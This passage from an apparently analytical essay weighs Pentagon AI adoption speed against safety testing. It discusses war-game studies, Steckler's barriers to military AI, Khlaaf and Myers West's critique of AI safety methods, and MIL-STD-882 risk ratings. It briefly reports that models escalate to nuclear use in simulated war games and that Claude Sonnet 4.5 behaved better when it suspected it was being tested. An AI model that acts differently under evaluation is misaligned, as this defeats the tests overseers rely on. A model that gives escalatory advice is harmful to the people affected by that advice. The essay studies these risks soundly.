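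*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) objects that war games exist to study human judgement, so a game between models reveals little about how human leaders would behave. The paper also suggests that models escalate because of what they are trained on. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter enemies. Officials are often more doubtful in private, but those discussions rarely end up in training data.

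This is a good reason not to use such games to predict a war between people, but a weaker reason to ignore them when choosing an AI adviser, because a model that learned from one-sided texts could give one-sided advice. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is handing a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that models already shape human strategists' discussions.

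The Pentagon could therefore reasonably say that none of these percentages apply to its own systems. Jensen and colleagues say that their multiple-choice format does not approximate real use, and the models they tested have since been replaced. But that objection is a reason to test the system that officers actually use, with its own instructions and documents. *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025), from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls some of the warnings overblown but also recommends that the Pentagon build its own evaluation team and introduce models in stages. Elbaum and Panter both worked at the Council, so these recommendations are not independent support for their experiment, but they show that critics of the war games also want more testing.

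### What slow adoption costs

Hegseth argues for speed by pointing to the danger of falling behind a rival, and people outside his department have made the same case in more detail. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, complain that the Pentagon runs promising trials and then fails to expand them. They write that AI can draft a contract in hours instead of weeks and help command centres make sense of large amounts of data. Both are former Pentagon officials, and Plumb ran the AI office whose demotion they were criticising. Horowitz also co-wrote the aircraft experiment on automation bias, so he knows the risks well. They argue that human oversight and accountability rules let the Pentagon adopt AI quickly and responsibly, but this depends on safeguards that are often weak or unfinished.

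Both delay and haste in adopting military equipment have killed people. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan waited years for vehicles that could withstand mines, and hundreds of people died because of the delay. In Vietnam, the military rushed out the M-16 rifle, which often failed. In the Second World War, it rushed the B-29 bomber into production and lost more of them to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

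A rough calculation shows when a test is worth the wait. Suppose new equipment would save *s* lives a month and a test would delay it by *T* months. If there is a chance *p* that the test will reveal a fault that would otherwise kill *L* people, the test saves lives overall when

p × L > s × T

If a vehicle would save five lives a month, delaying it for a three-month test means 15 people die who would have been saved. If a hidden fault would kill 100 people, the test is worthwhile only when the chance of finding such a fault is above 15%. Officials rarely know these numbers, but even rough estimates would show whether a disagreement is about the danger of the fault or the benefit of the equipment. Officials can sometimes avoid the choice by using the equipment for low-risk work while they test it for the rest.

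Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, identifies eight barriers to military AI, using drones as his main example.

| Barrier | Example | Steckler's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry enough computing power for complex decisions | Fund more research |
| Culture | The Army spent a decade treating drones as helpers for helicopters | Reward honest feedback |
| Bureaucracy | A plan for thousands of drones had delivered only hundreds by its deadline | Simplify buying, but keep minimum standards |
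| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Maintain support for investment |
| Industry | US drones depend on Chinese parts | Build capacity at home and with allies |
| Testing | A drone helicopter needed six years of development and tests after its first flight | Modernise and expand testing |
| Integration | New drones arrived without new doctrine | Train experts within units |
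| Human oversight | Permission to fire took up to an hour in Afghanistan | Keep people accountable |

Of the eight barriers to adoption, only testing and human oversight exist mainly for safety, and Steckler wants to modernise them rather than remove them. An agency that ignored every safety finding would still face the other six. Safety work can even speed up adoption if, as Steckler expects, soldiers use AI only as much as they trust it. During the 2024 fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of a US warship postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training, which makes the captain's decision look sensible.

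Ukraine has the best case for moving fast. Testing and approving a new drone there used to take one to two years and can now take as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if a drone goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." That works when a product is cheap and its failures are obvious. But if a language model invents part of an intelligence report, an agency may keep using the model for months before anyone notices.

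Caution can also leave people unprotected, as the Air Force's restriction on Patriot did in 2003. An agency therefore has its strongest case against acting on a finding when it can show who would be in danger without the system and for how long. A general warning about China lacks these details, and officials could use it against any safeguard.

### Khlaaf's defence of older standards

Some people resist AI safety findings because they object to the field's methods, not because they oppose caution. Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering and weakened its meaning. They call this "safety revisionism".

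In traditional engineering, a system is safe if it is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a particular use. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, thought engineers should measure risk and democratic institutions should decide how much was acceptable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Once a limit is agreed, engineers write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets the limit in the setting where it will be used.

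AI companies more often test whether a model in general has dangerous abilities or follows its developers' intentions. Khlaaf and Myers West object that nobody can show that a model is safe in general, just as no aviation regulator approves "vehicles" without asking what kind they are and where they will operate. They also criticize companies for choosing their own limits and for promising that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining one or saying how likely it may be.

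On this view, a military tester is right to refuse a company's general evaluation as a substitute for a test for a specific mission. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Jane Rathbun, then the Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf said the Pentagon had awarded its contracts for frontier models faster than proper testing and risk assessment usually allow.

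Their account is less convincing about misalignment. They treat the idea that a model might undermine safety measures as speculation, but a model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, could pass a traditional test too. Older standards also have to be enforced, and some nuclear weapons stayed in service without meeting the 1968 limits.

### How MIL-STD-882 rates a risk

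MIL-STD-882 is the Pentagon's main standard for system safety. Engineers identify a hazard, judge how bad the resulting accident could be and estimate how likely it is over the system's life. They then look up the risk level in a table. The table below comes from the 2012 edition, with the example probabilities from its appendix.

| Chance over the system's life | Catastrophic, such as a death | Critical, such as a permanent partial disability | Marginal, such as an injury that costs a day's work | Negligible |
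|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Software that recommends targets might sometimes mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one. If engineers estimate a 1 in 200 chance that this will lead to a fatal strike during the system's life, the severity is classed as catastrophic and the probability as occasional, so the risk is high.

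Suppose the Army adds a human reviewer. If the reviewer catches nine out of ten mistakes, the chance falls to 1 in 2,000 and the risk becomes serious. If the reviewer catches only half, the chance is 1 in 400 and the risk is still high. Even with the better reviewer, the Army could reach medium only by adding other safeguards that made a fatal strike another 500 times less likely.

The risk level determines who must accept the remaining risk. Under the Pentagon's rules when this edition appeared, a programme manager could accept a medium risk, but a high one needed approval from the service's top acquisition official. An agency could still use a dangerous system if a senior person took responsibility for the decision. The January 2026 AI strategy accepted "imperfect alignment" for the whole department, without rating the risk of any particular use.

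The table gives the same rating to a 1 in 2,000 chance of a death as to a 1 in 900,000 chance. It is also hard to apply to software, because engineers can seldom estimate how often software will fail. Under the standard, they therefore consider how much control the software has as well as how severe an accident could be. Software that acts alone needs more rigorous checks than software that only informs an operator. Research on automation bias suggests that the checks on advisory software may not be rigorous enough.

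Proving a low failure rate also takes a lot of testing. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a scale of safety levels, the strictest of which allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. The Pentagon wants new models to reach users within 30 days, so testers would have to run about 1,000 trials a day. Automating that many trials is easy, but making them resemble real missions is much harder.

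### How to tell good reasons from inertia

An agency's motives are hard to see, and its officials may sincerely believe a weak argument. What the agency did after it received the finding is easier to check:

- Did it run its own test? If an agency says that laboratory results do not apply to its work, it should be able to measure what happens there. For a language model, the test should use the same instructions, documents and time pressure as real work.
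- Did it give reasons that someone could prove wrong? "This setting hides one offender in five" is a claim that others can check, but "operational need" is not. Secret evidence can go to an inspector with clearance.
- Did it estimate the harm on both sides? Officials tend to count only the costs that reach them, such as lost leads or late deliveries.
- Did someone without a stake in the answer review the decision? For nuclear weapons, the armed services chaired their own review boards.
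- Did it reduce the danger in the meantime? The Army did this with Safeguard by keeping the warheads disconnected for as long as possible.
- Did it set a date to look again? A fair reason can expire, as the nuclear planners' reason for leaving out fire damage did once Brode's team had a method. With frontier models, an agency should also look again whenever it installs a new one.
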